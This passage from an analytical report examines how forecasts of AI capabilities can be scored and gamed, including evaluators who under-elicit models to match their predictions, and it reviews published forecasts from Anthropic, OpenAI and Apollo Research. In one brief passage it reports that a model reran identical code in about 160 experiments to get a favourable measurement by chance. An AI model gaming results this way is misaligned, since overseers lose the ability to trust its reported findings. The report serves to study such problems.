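Letting evaluators take turns revising a shared forecast would not be enough to ensure honesty. Chen and Kash describe a market that puts two options' chances of success at 80% and 30%, and a trader who believes the second figure should be 75%. The trader earns nothing by reporting 75%, because the decision-maker will choose the first option and never test the second. The trader does better by claiming 81%, which leads the decision-maker to choose the second option.

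Competition may also help choose the questions. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, consider a company deciding whether to replace its old software. If the forecast separates minor from major failures, the old system has the higher expected value, at 7.6 against 7.45. If the forecast distinguishes only success from failure, and the company assumes that the outcomes within each group are equally likely, the new system appears better, at 7.75 against 7.4. A forecast about "any incident" could mislead a developer in the same way. Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can reliably get a single expert to supply the simplest set of outcomes that leads to the right decision. This can be done with two experts if the second earns a reward for splitting an outcome in a way that changes the decision.

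All of these schemes assume that evaluators care about their scores and not about the decision. That is doubtful for a consultancy that hopes for another contract, or a safety organisation that wants slower development. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) designs scores for experts with such interests, but a payment that offsets an interest has to be about as large as the interest. A few hundredths of a Brier point will not outweigh a strong view about whether a model should be released. This is a good reason to be careful about tying pauses directly to forecasts, as an Anthropic employee has warned.

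### Questions that a forecast can hardly affect

Choosing better questions is usually easier than repairing the score. Precautions change what people do with a model much more than they change what the model can do. OpenAI's precautions around Astra, for example, did not stop the company from finding that the model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A forecast of that finding would have resolved despite the precautions, while the outcome of a forecast about attacks carried out with Astra would have depended heavily on them.

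The safest questions concern tests that someone will run whatever the developer decides about release. Short horizons also help. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid forecasters who predicted only a short time ahead so that new policies would have little chance to affect the numbers.

| Question | How a forecast could change the answer | What the organisers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Will further elicitation raise a model's score to 40 out of 100? | Very little, if the model version and the budget are fixed | Commit to running the test regardless of the release decision |
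| Will the developer's next model pass a named test by June? | The developer may delay the model or train it differently | Ask about the next model whenever it arrives, and seal the forecast until then |
| Will the developer announce that a model has crossed a threshold? | The developer may stop the project or interpret the threshold differently (and it also decides the answer, which is a conflict of interest) | Ask about the result of an outside test instead |
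| Will outsiders jailbreak the model within 60 days of release? | The developer may add safeguards or cancel the release, and more people may try | Ask for one forecast for each package of safeguards |
| Will someone use the model in a serious attack? | In all of these ways | Publish the forecast but leave it out of the rankings |

A forecast can affect the outcome of even the first question. A developer that sees a forecast of 70% might retrain the model before the test, or give the testers less help. The organisers can prevent most of this by fixing the model version beforehand and keeping the forecasts sealed until the results are known. The developer can still receive the evaluator's ordinary safety report in the meantime, although a clear report will reveal roughly what the evaluator expects.

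Choosing questions in this way largely leaves out how people respond to the model, and the danger to the public depends a great deal on that response. A test score has little to do with how people respond, which is why it is easy to keep a forecast of the score from changing it.

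## Who writes and resolves the questions, and how scores can be gamed

An evaluator can improve its score without forecasting any better, even when its forecasts can't affect what a developer does with a model. The first opportunity to do this is in the choice of questions.

### Easy questions and empty answers

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work out when a forecaster gains by skipping a question. Suppose an evaluator has a mean Brier score of 0.16. If an event has a true probability $q$, even someone who knows $q$ exactly expects a penalty of $q(1-q)$, which is more than 0.16 whenever $q$ is between 20% and 80%. To protect its average, the evaluator should skip these questions. A forecast between 40% and 60% would make the average worse whatever happened. The most informative questions, those near 50%, would therefore get the fewest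 answers.

Measuring each score against a baseline doesn't solve this. If the baseline forecast is 5% and the evaluator knows that the event won't happen, a forecast of 0% beats the baseline by only 0.0025. An evaluator whose average lead is 0.02 would lower that average by answering. Organisers could add up the leads instead of averaging them, but that rewards answering everything, if necessary by copying the other forecasters. The crowd's average forecast never has a worse Brier score than its members have on average, so copying it is a safe way to collect points. At least one of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus's leaderboard had done worse per question than the site's community forecast.

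The remedy is to give all evaluators the same list of questions and set a rule for blanks. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, requires answers to 95% of the questions and counts a missing answer as 50%. A gentler rule for evaluators would fill each blank with the baseline forecast $b$ and average over the whole list. An evaluator who believes the probability is $q$ and reports it expects to improve on the baseline by $(q-b)^2$. This is never negative, so skipping a question never improves the expected score, and a biology specialist who leaves the cyber questions blank gets the baseline's score on them.

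A common list of questions is fair only if the evaluators have similar access to the model, which developers may not grant. It also needs independent question writers. First Proof, which tests AI systems on unpublished research mathematics, shows how much work it takes to separate the roles fully. For its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), outside mathematicians submitted the problems, an editorial board ran the AI systems with one attempt per problem, and roughly 30 referees graded the solutions double-blind. The process took from August to the middle of October for ten problems.

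Independent writers may still ask questions whose answers nobody needs. The forecasting company Good Judgment takes its topics from decision-makers, and its *Not So Fast* warns that forecasting otherwise risks becoming a parlour game. Regulators and developers' safety staff could likewise say which decisions they face and leave the questions' exact wording and thresholds to someone else.

### Late forecasts

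An evaluator that waits to forecast may hear from the people running the test how it is going. Even ordinary news helps. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, Dominus compared the market price on the day forecasts were due with the price ten days earlier. The later price had the better Brier score, 0.0767 against 0.0843. That difference is about half the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in the test by Bosse and colleagues.

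All forecasts should be due before the test begins. Evaluators who want to keep a forecast private at first can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if they changed the file. The file has to include some random text, since otherwise anyone could compute the fingerprints of "1%", "2%" and so on until one matched. An evaluator could also submit fingerprints of several different forecasts and reveal only the one that turned out best. To prevent this, the organisers should accept only one fingerprint per question from each evaluator and score a forecast as completely wrong if the evaluator refuses to reveal it.

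Sealing is cheap, but an early deadline excludes whatever evaluators learn afterwards. Letting them update their forecasts creates a new problem when a question can resolve early. Suppose the question is whether a developer will announce a threshold crossing within a year. An evaluator sees a 10% chance of an announcement at the end of the second week, and no chance after that. Some platforms average the Brier score over the days that the question was open. If the answer is "yes", the forecast $p$ from the first two weeks makes up the whole score, but if it is "no", that forecast counts for only 2 weeks in 52. The expected penalty from it is

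$$0.1(1-p)^2 + 0.9\cdot\tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2,$$

which is lowest at 74%, although the evaluator believes 10%. Dividing by the planned length of the question instead of the actual length restores honesty. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out this flaw during the US government tournament that made its name, and that the other participants had voted not to correct it. Evaluators could avoid the issue by submitting one forecast on one date.

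### Who runs the deciding test

The easiest way to be right about a test is to run it. Take the earlier question of whether model M will solve at least 40 of 100 cyber tasks after further elicitation, and suppose that the evaluator does the elicitation itself. With full effort, M has a 30% chance of reaching 40. With a half-hearted effort, it has a 5% chance. The table shows the expected Brier penalty for three forecasts:

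| Forecast | Full effort (30% chance) | Half-hearted effort (5% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.110 |
| 15% | 0.233 | 0.058 |
| 5% | 0.273 | 0.048 |

An evaluator that has forecast 15% saves money and cuts its expected penalty by three quarters if it puts less effort into its tests. One that plans this from the start will forecast 5%, and over many questions its record will look perfectly calibrated. Its weak tests will also give the developer false reassurance about the model, which is worse than a misleading score. For forecasts above 50%, the evaluator gains instead by trying harder than the question allows.

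Economists have studied the same problem in companies that let employees bet on whether a project will finish on time. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) presents a model in which employees who bet on success work to bring it about, while those who bet against it work to prevent it. Their efforts generally cancel only in part. If two traders are equally cautious, the one whose belief is closer to 50% can shift the probability more with the same effort, and so tries harder. Staffing the elicitation team with one optimist and one pessimist would therefore not guarantee a fair test.

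Forecasters who can influence an outcome can do more damage by colluding than by working against each other. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses two players who may bet one after the other and then both vote on the outcome. In one example, which uses a quadratic score like Brier's, the players end up colluding unless the second is more than 95% likely to stay out of the betting. The first sets the price at 75% or 25%, the second moves it to 100% or 0%, and both vote to match. The final forecast is exactly right, but it reveals almost nothing about what either player knew. Two evaluators would have a similar opportunity if they forecast the result of a test they will run together.

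In the sample question, a separate team with a fixed budget did the elicitation and a separate resolver made the decision, which avoided this problem. A minimum spend discourages too little effort, and a maximum discourages too much. Neither the team nor the resolver should see the forecasts until it has finished its work. The team could still spend its budget without trying hard, so the organisers could occasionally test it with a model whose abilities they already know from earlier work.

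Independence is the most expensive of these remedies. Forty separate efforts on the scale of the sample question would cost $8 million a year in computing and take nearly 14 years of engineers' time. One team can settle dozens of questions about different tasks in a single effort, but the answers would all depend on how good that team was. Few organisations have the skills, so the team will often come from a rival evaluator.

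Guarding against manipulation may be worthwhile even if every evaluator is honest. In the experiment in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who suspected manipulation lost trust in the market and chose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated it.

### What competition does to honest forecasters

Even if nobody cheats, a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report a probability closer to 0% or 100% than the one they believe, as Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) show in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, and the rival reports 90%. If the first forecaster honestly reports 80%, they win only if the event does not happen, which they consider 20%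 likely. Reporting 95% instead raises their chance of winning, as they see it, to 80%, because they then win whenever the event happens.

The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, exploited this by modelling the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searching for the entry most likely to win a prize. Sempere and Lawsen simulated contests with ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters who replaced their forecast closest to 50% with 0% or 100% at random reached the top five most often. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly did worst of the four simulated types of entrant, behind even unskilled forecasters, some of whom were lucky. Longer contests weaken the incentive to misreport, but evaluators' records will remain short for years.

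Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty strictly the best choice, but a lottery can. Each of $n$ evaluators starts with a $1/n$ chance of the prize, and the organisers raise or lower it according to how the evaluator's score compares with the others' average. This barely rewards skill. With two evaluators whose mean Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.20, the better one wins 55% of the time, and with ten evaluators nobody's chance can exceed 20%. Holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most would raise the better evaluator's chance in the two-person case to about 74% over 40 questions. But this version guarantees honesty only if the evaluators regard the questions as independent, and the outcomes of questions about AI progress usually share a cause.

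Instead of running a contest, the organisers can publish everyone's scores without a prize, or pay evaluators by relative scores like Hudson's. Kilgour and Gerchak had already shown in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* that such scores reward honesty. Relative payments also reward anyone who can enter bad forecasts under other names, but there are so few evaluators that the organisers could easily check who owns each one.

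Rivals also have a reason to withhold what they know. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with $50,000 in prizes, attracted so few forecasts in its first round that the organisers began to require at least three published comments from each participant. One leading forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less after realising that sharing brought no personal benefit. An evaluator that discovers a better way to elicit dangerous capabilities should tell the others immediately, but a ranking would give it a reason to wait. Scoring the evaluators as a group removes that reason, but then the score doesn't show which is best.

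Concern for reputation distorts forecasts even without a ranking, and can do so in either direction. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies forecasters who want to seem well informed. Suppose that everyone expects M to solve 30 tasks, but one evaluator's private tests point to 50. If the public and private evidence are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 40. Readers who trust the evaluator will infer from a forecast of 40 that its tests pointed to 50. But the evaluator expects a result of 40, so it will look most accurate if readers think its tests pointed to 40. It therefore forecasts 35, which would be the honest forecast if they had. Readers eventually catch on, and the forecasts then become unbiased but vaguer. In a winner-take-all contest with very many entrants, the same evaluator would forecast about 42, because fewer rivals would share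 the prize for an unusual result.

Forecasters who know that they are good have another motive to exaggerate, since bold forecasts suggest strong private evidence. The studies of financial forecasters that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite fit exaggeration better than timidity. An evaluator with unusually deep access to an AI model may well be tempted to exaggerate too. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasters report honestly if the audience commits in advance to judging them only by the size of their errors. This is a good argument for a published scoring formula, although clients and journalists may still admire bold forecasts.

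### What a score should lead to

The more that depends on a score, the more an evaluator gains by gaming it. Scores are safest to use as private feedback, because an evaluator that cheats only misleads itself. An evaluator can learn from them, for instance, that it regularly underestimates what further elicitation will find. However, private scores don't help outsiders decide which evaluators to trust, so it makes sense to start with private feedback but not to stop there.

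Publication gives outsiders that information, but evaluators can report only their good rounds. The organisers should therefore register every participant before a round begins and publish every score afterwards.

A developer or regulator could give more weight to evaluators with better records. After a few dozen questions the weights should still be nearly equal, since most of the difference in scores will be due to luck. Extra weight also gives an evaluator that favors a particular decision more influence over it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a way to score recommendations by how valuable the recommended action would have been given what happened, whether or not anyone followed the advice. This works for the recommendation "treat M as above the threshold" if an outside team will test M regardless. Otherwise it can fail for the same reason as conditional forecasts.

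Accrediting evaluators by their scores sets a pass mark, which encourages them to gamble. Suppose an evaluator needs a mean Brier score of at most 0.20 over 40 questions, which means a total of at most 8. After 39 questions its total is 7.9, and it believes the last event has a 50% chance of happening. An honest forecast of 50% would add 0.25, so the evaluator would fail whatever happened. A forecast of 30% would add only 0.09 if the event didn't happen, so the evaluator would have an even chance of passing. It would be better to base accreditation on how evaluators take part, such as whether they answer every question on time and let someone else run the tests that resolve the questions, and to publish their scores separately.

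In Chan's licensing case, the regulator's response to poor predictions depends on how much harm the model could do. At the severe end, Chan mentions blocking release or further training until the developer predicts well in a later round. Because one round is so noisy, a bad score seems a good reason to demand more tests, which are useful even if the developer was unlucky, but blocking a model on that evidence alone would be hard to defend. A good score may also be luck, so it shouldn't excuse a developer from tests it would otherwise have to run.

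All of this is harder with only a handful of evaluators. If a regulator withdrew accreditation from two out of four, it might have nobody left to test the next model. An organisation can also keep a good record after the people who earned it have left, so the organisers should record each forecast under the names of the staff responsible as well as the organisation's. Staff turnover especially weakens incentives on long questions. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster who expected to gain many points if a question soon resolved "yes" and probably wouldn't care about the score by the time it could resolve "no", years later.

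Some results will have to stay secret because they concern biological weapons or unreleased models. The resolver could publish the scores immediately and the questions later, or never. But a developer that could veto publication after seeing the scores would approve only the flattering ones, so the parties have to agree on the terms of publication before the scores are known. An outside body, such as a government institute, would also need to see the secret results, since the public could not check the resolver's work.

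### AI forecasters as a cheap comparison

AI forecasters can fill in for some of the missing competitors. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), an AI forecaster is usually a leading general-purpose model with a scaffold that takes it through a long research process. It can answer every question in every round, and the organisers can keep the same version for years, so staff turnover doesn't disrupt its record.

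In the summer of 2026, people disagreed about whether AI systems forecast well enough to be a demanding comparison. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. A test comparing the best system, from Cassi AI, with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions.

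Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied that the AI systems had been compared with a two-year-old snapshot of superforecasters' performance. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although discussion and updating are central to their method. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying prediction markets. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

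The complaint about the snapshot is now much weaker. Metaculus runs a live contest between AI forecasters and its own professionals, and Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the lead was 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places.

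The complaint about copying matters more for evaluators. Dominus found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did significantly worse on market questions than the price they had been shown, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. The Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models lack the research tools of the best systems, so their scores understate what AI can do. Still, few questions about an unreleased model's test scores will have a market price, so an AI forecaster may do worse on them than its general record suggests.

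Organisers can estimate what an evaluator contributes by running an AI forecaster twice on each question, once with only public information and once with the evaluator's notes and test results added, but not the evaluator's forecast. They should use models from several developers, so that no company's model is the only one forecasting its successor's capabilities, and run them where confidential notes can't leak. The difference between the two AI scores estimates how much the evaluator's private evidence improves the forecasts. The difference between the second AI score and the evaluator's own score estimates how much the evaluator's judgement adds to that evidence. If it adds nothing, a developer could leave the forecasting to the software, but would still need the evaluator to do the testing that produced the notes.

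## Forecasts that developers and evaluators have already made

A few developers and evaluators have published numerical forecasts about AI capabilities, though mostly without fixed criteria or an independent resolver. Anthropic has done so more than once, and its forecasts show how easily a question can become impossible to resolve before anyone scores the forecast.

### Anthropic's estimates for Claude 3 Opus

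Anthropic's May 2024 evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model, gave a rough measure of the elicitation gap. Anthropic's teams had estimated the model's chances of crossing warning lines after three more months of work on elicitation, with no additional pretraining (the first and largest stage of training). The estimates were 30% for autonomy, 30% for at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyber.

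Anthropic defined a red line as marking abilities that would be too dangerous under its existing precautions. Its yellow-line tests were easier versions of the red-line tests, so a model that failed them would fail the harder ones too. For example, a yellow-line test of whether a model could spread by itself might leave out the step of registering a misspelt web domain. If a model passed the yellow-line tests, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it had either strengthened its protections or shown with new tests that the model was still below the red line.

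The criteria were unclear even to the forecasters. The published wording for autonomy referred to the "current" yellow line, but an Anthropic employee who had contributed estimates later said that theirs were about the tests Anthropic would use in the next round. Colleagues might have had the current tests in mind. The employee also cautioned against reading much confidence into the 30%, because it partly reflected uncertainty about what the next tests would be and because calibration training had taught the employee to avoid very low probabilities. Since the forecasters may have answered different questions, their average estimates would have been hard to score even if Anthropic had published every later result.

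Someone had asked the employee how high the probability would have to be before Anthropic treated a line as already crossed. The question was reasonable, because the policy required Anthropic to test with close to its best elicitation methods, and a 30% chance of crossing within three months suggests that better methods may be near. The employee answered that Anthropic should carry on almost regardless of the number, because the yellow line was already a buffer below the red line, and the policy added a second buffer of six times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms). A pause based on the forecast would therefore duplicate a precaution and distort the estimates. The employee thought the estimates were more useful for setting priorities, since a high number suggests that harder tests or more research on elicitation would be worth the money.

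The warning about distortion is sound, for the reasons given earlier about forecasts that change decisions. The argument about duplication depends on how well Anthropic could measure its buffers. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer's size, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". Anthropic was therefore relying partly on forecasts to estimate a buffer that was supposed to make acting on forecasts unnecessary. It considered the risk minimal at the time but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future.

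Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* is the nearest thing to an outcome for the Claude 3 Opus forecasts. It was published in June 2024, about three months after Claude 3 Opus was released. The new model was stronger, solving 64% of the problems on an internal coding test, for example, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus. It did not exceed Anthropic's safety thresholds for weapons, cyber or autonomy. But Anthropic had redesigned its tests and set new thresholds, and its autonomy tests now measured whether the model could write code of professional quality. The addendum doesn't mention the earlier forecasts.

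Claude 3 Opus was also no longer due for retesting, because Anthropic's practice was to retest its most capable model every three months, and that model was now Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the autonomy threshold with a "checkpoint" that would lead to further evaluation, because it had concluded that the abilities it had originally worried about did not require stronger safeguards. These changes left the autonomy forecast with no scheduled test and no threshold to score it against.

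A generous resolver could argue that if a stronger model stayed below the new thresholds, Claude 3 Opus would probably have stayed below the old ones. All three answers would then be "no", and the mean Brier score would be

$$\frac{0.3^2+0.3^2+0.05^2}{3} = 0.061.$$

Forecasts of 10%, 10% and 1% would have scored 0.007. By MacKay's bound, however, the gap between these two sets of forecasts could have a standard deviation of up to 0.095 from luck alone, so we could learn almost nothing from a gap of 0.054. Under Anthropic's own forecasts, the chance of three "no" answers was 47% if the outcomes were independent, and higher if a general improvement in elicitation would have helped the model in all three areas.

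### A forecasting step in the policy

The October 2024 policy also required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results on the same tasks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) makes forecasting the last of four parts of a full assessment, after mapping the threats, running the tests and eliciting the model's abilities. Staff must informally forecast how likely further training and elicitation are to improve the test results before the next full round. A footnote describes estimating both how much widely available elicitation techniques may improve and how the model will perform on the same tasks when the next round begins.

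The second estimate would make a good resolvable question. It concerns a particular model, and it keeps the tasks fixed, which would have prevented the confusion over Claude 3 Opus. It would also resolve fairly soon, because Anthropic planned another round after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in elicitation. But the forecasting step does not require probabilities, a named resolver or a comparison of the forecasts with the results. According to the footnote, the aim is to improve the forecasts until "they can be relied upon for risk judgments". Staff would probably struggle to tell when the forecasts were that reliable without scoring them.

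The policy's main standard also contains a forecast. To keep its existing safeguards, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This claim covers the months after the test as well as the test itself, and Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the future effects of these enhancements are very difficult to estimate. An evaluator could make the standard easier to check by stating the probability that the same model will reach a threshold before the next round of testing, and by listing beforehand which advances would count as surprising.

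Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, has no equivalent forecasting step. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the evidence about each model's capabilities, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk and the plans for monitoring it. In each report, Anthropic must also review changes in safeguards, models it deployed internally since the previous report, and safety goals it failed to meet. It does not have to review what it had expected its models to be able to do.

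Anthropic does grade itself publicly on the safety goals. In April 2026, for instance, it recorded that it had launched a set of ambitious research projects and completed an internal report on safeguards, as planned. Meeting such goals depends largely on the company's own effort, so the grades measure how well it keeps to its plans and say little about how well it predicts its models' abilities. Risk Reports already appear on a regular schedule, so each could give probabilities for the next round's test results and score the previous round's forecasts.

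### Four even bets on an entry-level researcher

Anthropic's staff still make forecasts about particular models. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a survey of 18 participants about the model's strengths and limitations. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffolding.

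The condition resembles the one for Claude 3 Opus, but the event is much harder to observe. Research jobs involve many kinds of work, and the survey results don't specify which tasks a replacement would have to do, who would resolve the forecast, or any deadline beyond the three months. Participants named weaknesses such as managing ambiguous week-long projects, understanding the organisation's priorities, and checking results. A resolver could test these by giving the model and several new employees the same week-long projects and having reviewers grade the work without knowing who did it.

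The published answers would be hard to score even if the outcome were clear. The four forecasts of 50% would get the same Brier score whether or not the event happened. The card gives no probabilities for the other 13 participants. If all 13 were below 50% and the participant who thought the model already qualified counts as 100%, the group's average could be anywhere from 17% to almost 53%.

Anthropic suspected that its survey numbers would fall if it discussed the question with participants, as they had after a similar survey for the previous model, but it didn't hold that discussion this time. Discussion could correct misunderstandings about what counts as a replacement, and it could also make people less willing to disagree with the company's conclusion. Scorers should record the answers from before and after any discussion to see whether it improved the forecasts.

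Anthropic was more sceptical than the four. It published examples of the model's mistakes, including about 160 experiments in which the model mostly reran identical code to try to get a favourable measurement by chance. Anthropic had assigned several employees to such problems for months and did not believe that better elicitation would generally solve them. This is an opposing forecast, but Anthropic did not quantify it.

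The system card gives another reason to be careful with early impressions. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first appeared, or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it investigated only the positive claims, so the follow-up could reveal overestimates but not contributions that everyone had missed.

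Later safety assessments don't settle the survey question because the threshold had changed. Version 2.2 of the policy had a separate threshold for the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. By April 2026, the threshold was instead the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic has since found that a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, does not reach this higher threshold, but a model could fall short of it and still be able to do all of an entry-level researcher's work.

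### When the expectation is enough

According to the system card, answers to the same survey were consistent with Anthropic not being on track to make two years of progress in one because of this model. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of widely varying answers). Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. It thought doubling the pace this way would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.

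In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This doesn't contradict the April assessment, which concerned the effect of a single model.

Version 3.4 allows for such a judgement. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth, or two normal years of progress in one. It must also be plausible that automation is responsible for much of the doubling, and the continuing trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

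An expectation had therefore become a trigger, two years after an Anthropic employee had warned against tying a pause to one. The trigger doesn't require a pause, but if a model crosses the threshold and the public version of a Risk Report about it leaves out important information, for example, Anthropic must have at least one outside party review the report. There is a good case for acting on expectations here, because by the time anyone has observed a year of doubled progress, much of the chance to prepare for it may have passed. But "expect" could mean a probability of 51% or 95%, and the filing's basis for the claim is too general to score.

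Anthropic could at least turn the rate of progress into a forecast. It might specify benchmarks in advance and state the probability that its models will improve at least twice as fast on them over the next 12 months as they did in a fixed earlier period. The choice of earlier period would matter. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into an index and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date used to divide the two periods.

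The cause of an acceleration is harder to resolve. In April, Anthropic attributed its faster progress to human research, mainly because of interviews with the people responsible. It described the interviews as its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. An outsider with access to internal data would be better placed to resolve the question. METR played a similar role in an assessment published on November 5, 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that this was probably mostly because AI helped with the research.

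Forecasters would also need the threshold's definition to stay fixed. Anthropic clarified this threshold in April 2026 and revised it in July, when it decided that a steady overall pace of progress would not count as crossing it, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Someone who predicted in February that the threshold would be crossed could have been right under one version and wrong under another.

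OpenAI warned that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and within a month it judged that the model had it. The warning can't be scored for calibration, because "cannot rule out" is as consistent with a 5% chance as with an 80% one.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The CRPS can grade a distribution over dates, even before the event happens. Each day that passes without such a model adds a penalty equal to the square of the probability the developer had given to having one by that day. A probability of 50% would add 0.25 for that day, and a probability of 10% would add 0.01. The developer's own judgement would still strongly influence when a model counted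 as having exceeded the tier.

### The Apollo Research and MATS forecasts for January 2026

Forecasts about public benchmarks are easier to check. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues at Apollo Research and the MATS research programme used their trend curve to predict January 2026 scores on three benchmarks. These were SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where a score of 1 matches the expert baseline).

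For the first two, the paper gives separate forecasts for agents with the team's own simple scaffold and for the best public agents. It also estimates when scores will reach a high level. The table shows the forecasts for the best public agents, except on RE-Bench, where the only data came from tests with little elicitation.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Result | Forecast date for a high score (95% interval) | Outcome |
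|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | 90% by March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | 93.9% in April 2026 |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% | 90% by December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | Probably reached by April 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | Needs a test with similarly light elicitation | 1 by December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) | Needs the same test |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the Cybench result for the end of 2025. The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low, while the SWE-bench Verified forecast was about six points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored new techniques that let models use more computing power on each answer, which fits the Cybench error but not the SWE-bench Verified one.

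Elicitation may explain part of the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast for the best agents was 33 points higher than for the simple scaffold, but on Cybench it was only 11 points higher. Pimpale and colleagues thought the gap was smaller on Cybench because people had put far less effort into getting high scores there. If so, a curve fitted to those early attempts would predict scores that were too low once more people began to try.

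The root-mean-square error of the two forecasts was about 12 points. That is only somewhat worse than the 9.5 points in the team's tests on past models, even though these forecasts looked almost a year ahead and some of the tests looked just two months ahead. Treating each forecast as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 9.5 points gives a CRPS of 3.7 for SWE-bench Verified and 11.0 for Cybench. The curve was also slightly closer to the actual results than the median answers in a survey from the same period. Those medians were 62% for Cybench and, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 88% for SWE-bench Verified. Two benchmarks are far too few to show that the curve was better.

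The curve's central estimate for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026. *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, an online discussion of the model's release, puts Mythos Preview at 93.9% in early April, up from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% two months earlier. The curve would therefore have seemed too optimistic in January and nearly perfect in April. An organiser who chose the scoring date afterwards could support either judgement, which is a good reason to score forecasts for a benchmark at several dates fixed in advance.

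A strict resolver might not count the April result, because Pimpale and colleagues define a model's release date as the day it became available to the public, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. It is also unclear what the score measures. OpenAI's audit had found about 82 flawed problems among the benchmark's 500, and Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems in all. If the audit was right, the model passed the tests on at least 50 flawed problems, perhaps by guessing unstated requirements or because it had seen the solutions in training.

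The evidence on the date is less direct for Cybench. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was saturating nearly all of its internal cyber tests and the external ones it knew of. If Cybench was among them, scores crossed 90% no later than the first month of the 95% interval, at least eight months before the central estimate. The interval for RE-Bench spans almost eight years, so hardly any outcome could count strongly against that forecast.

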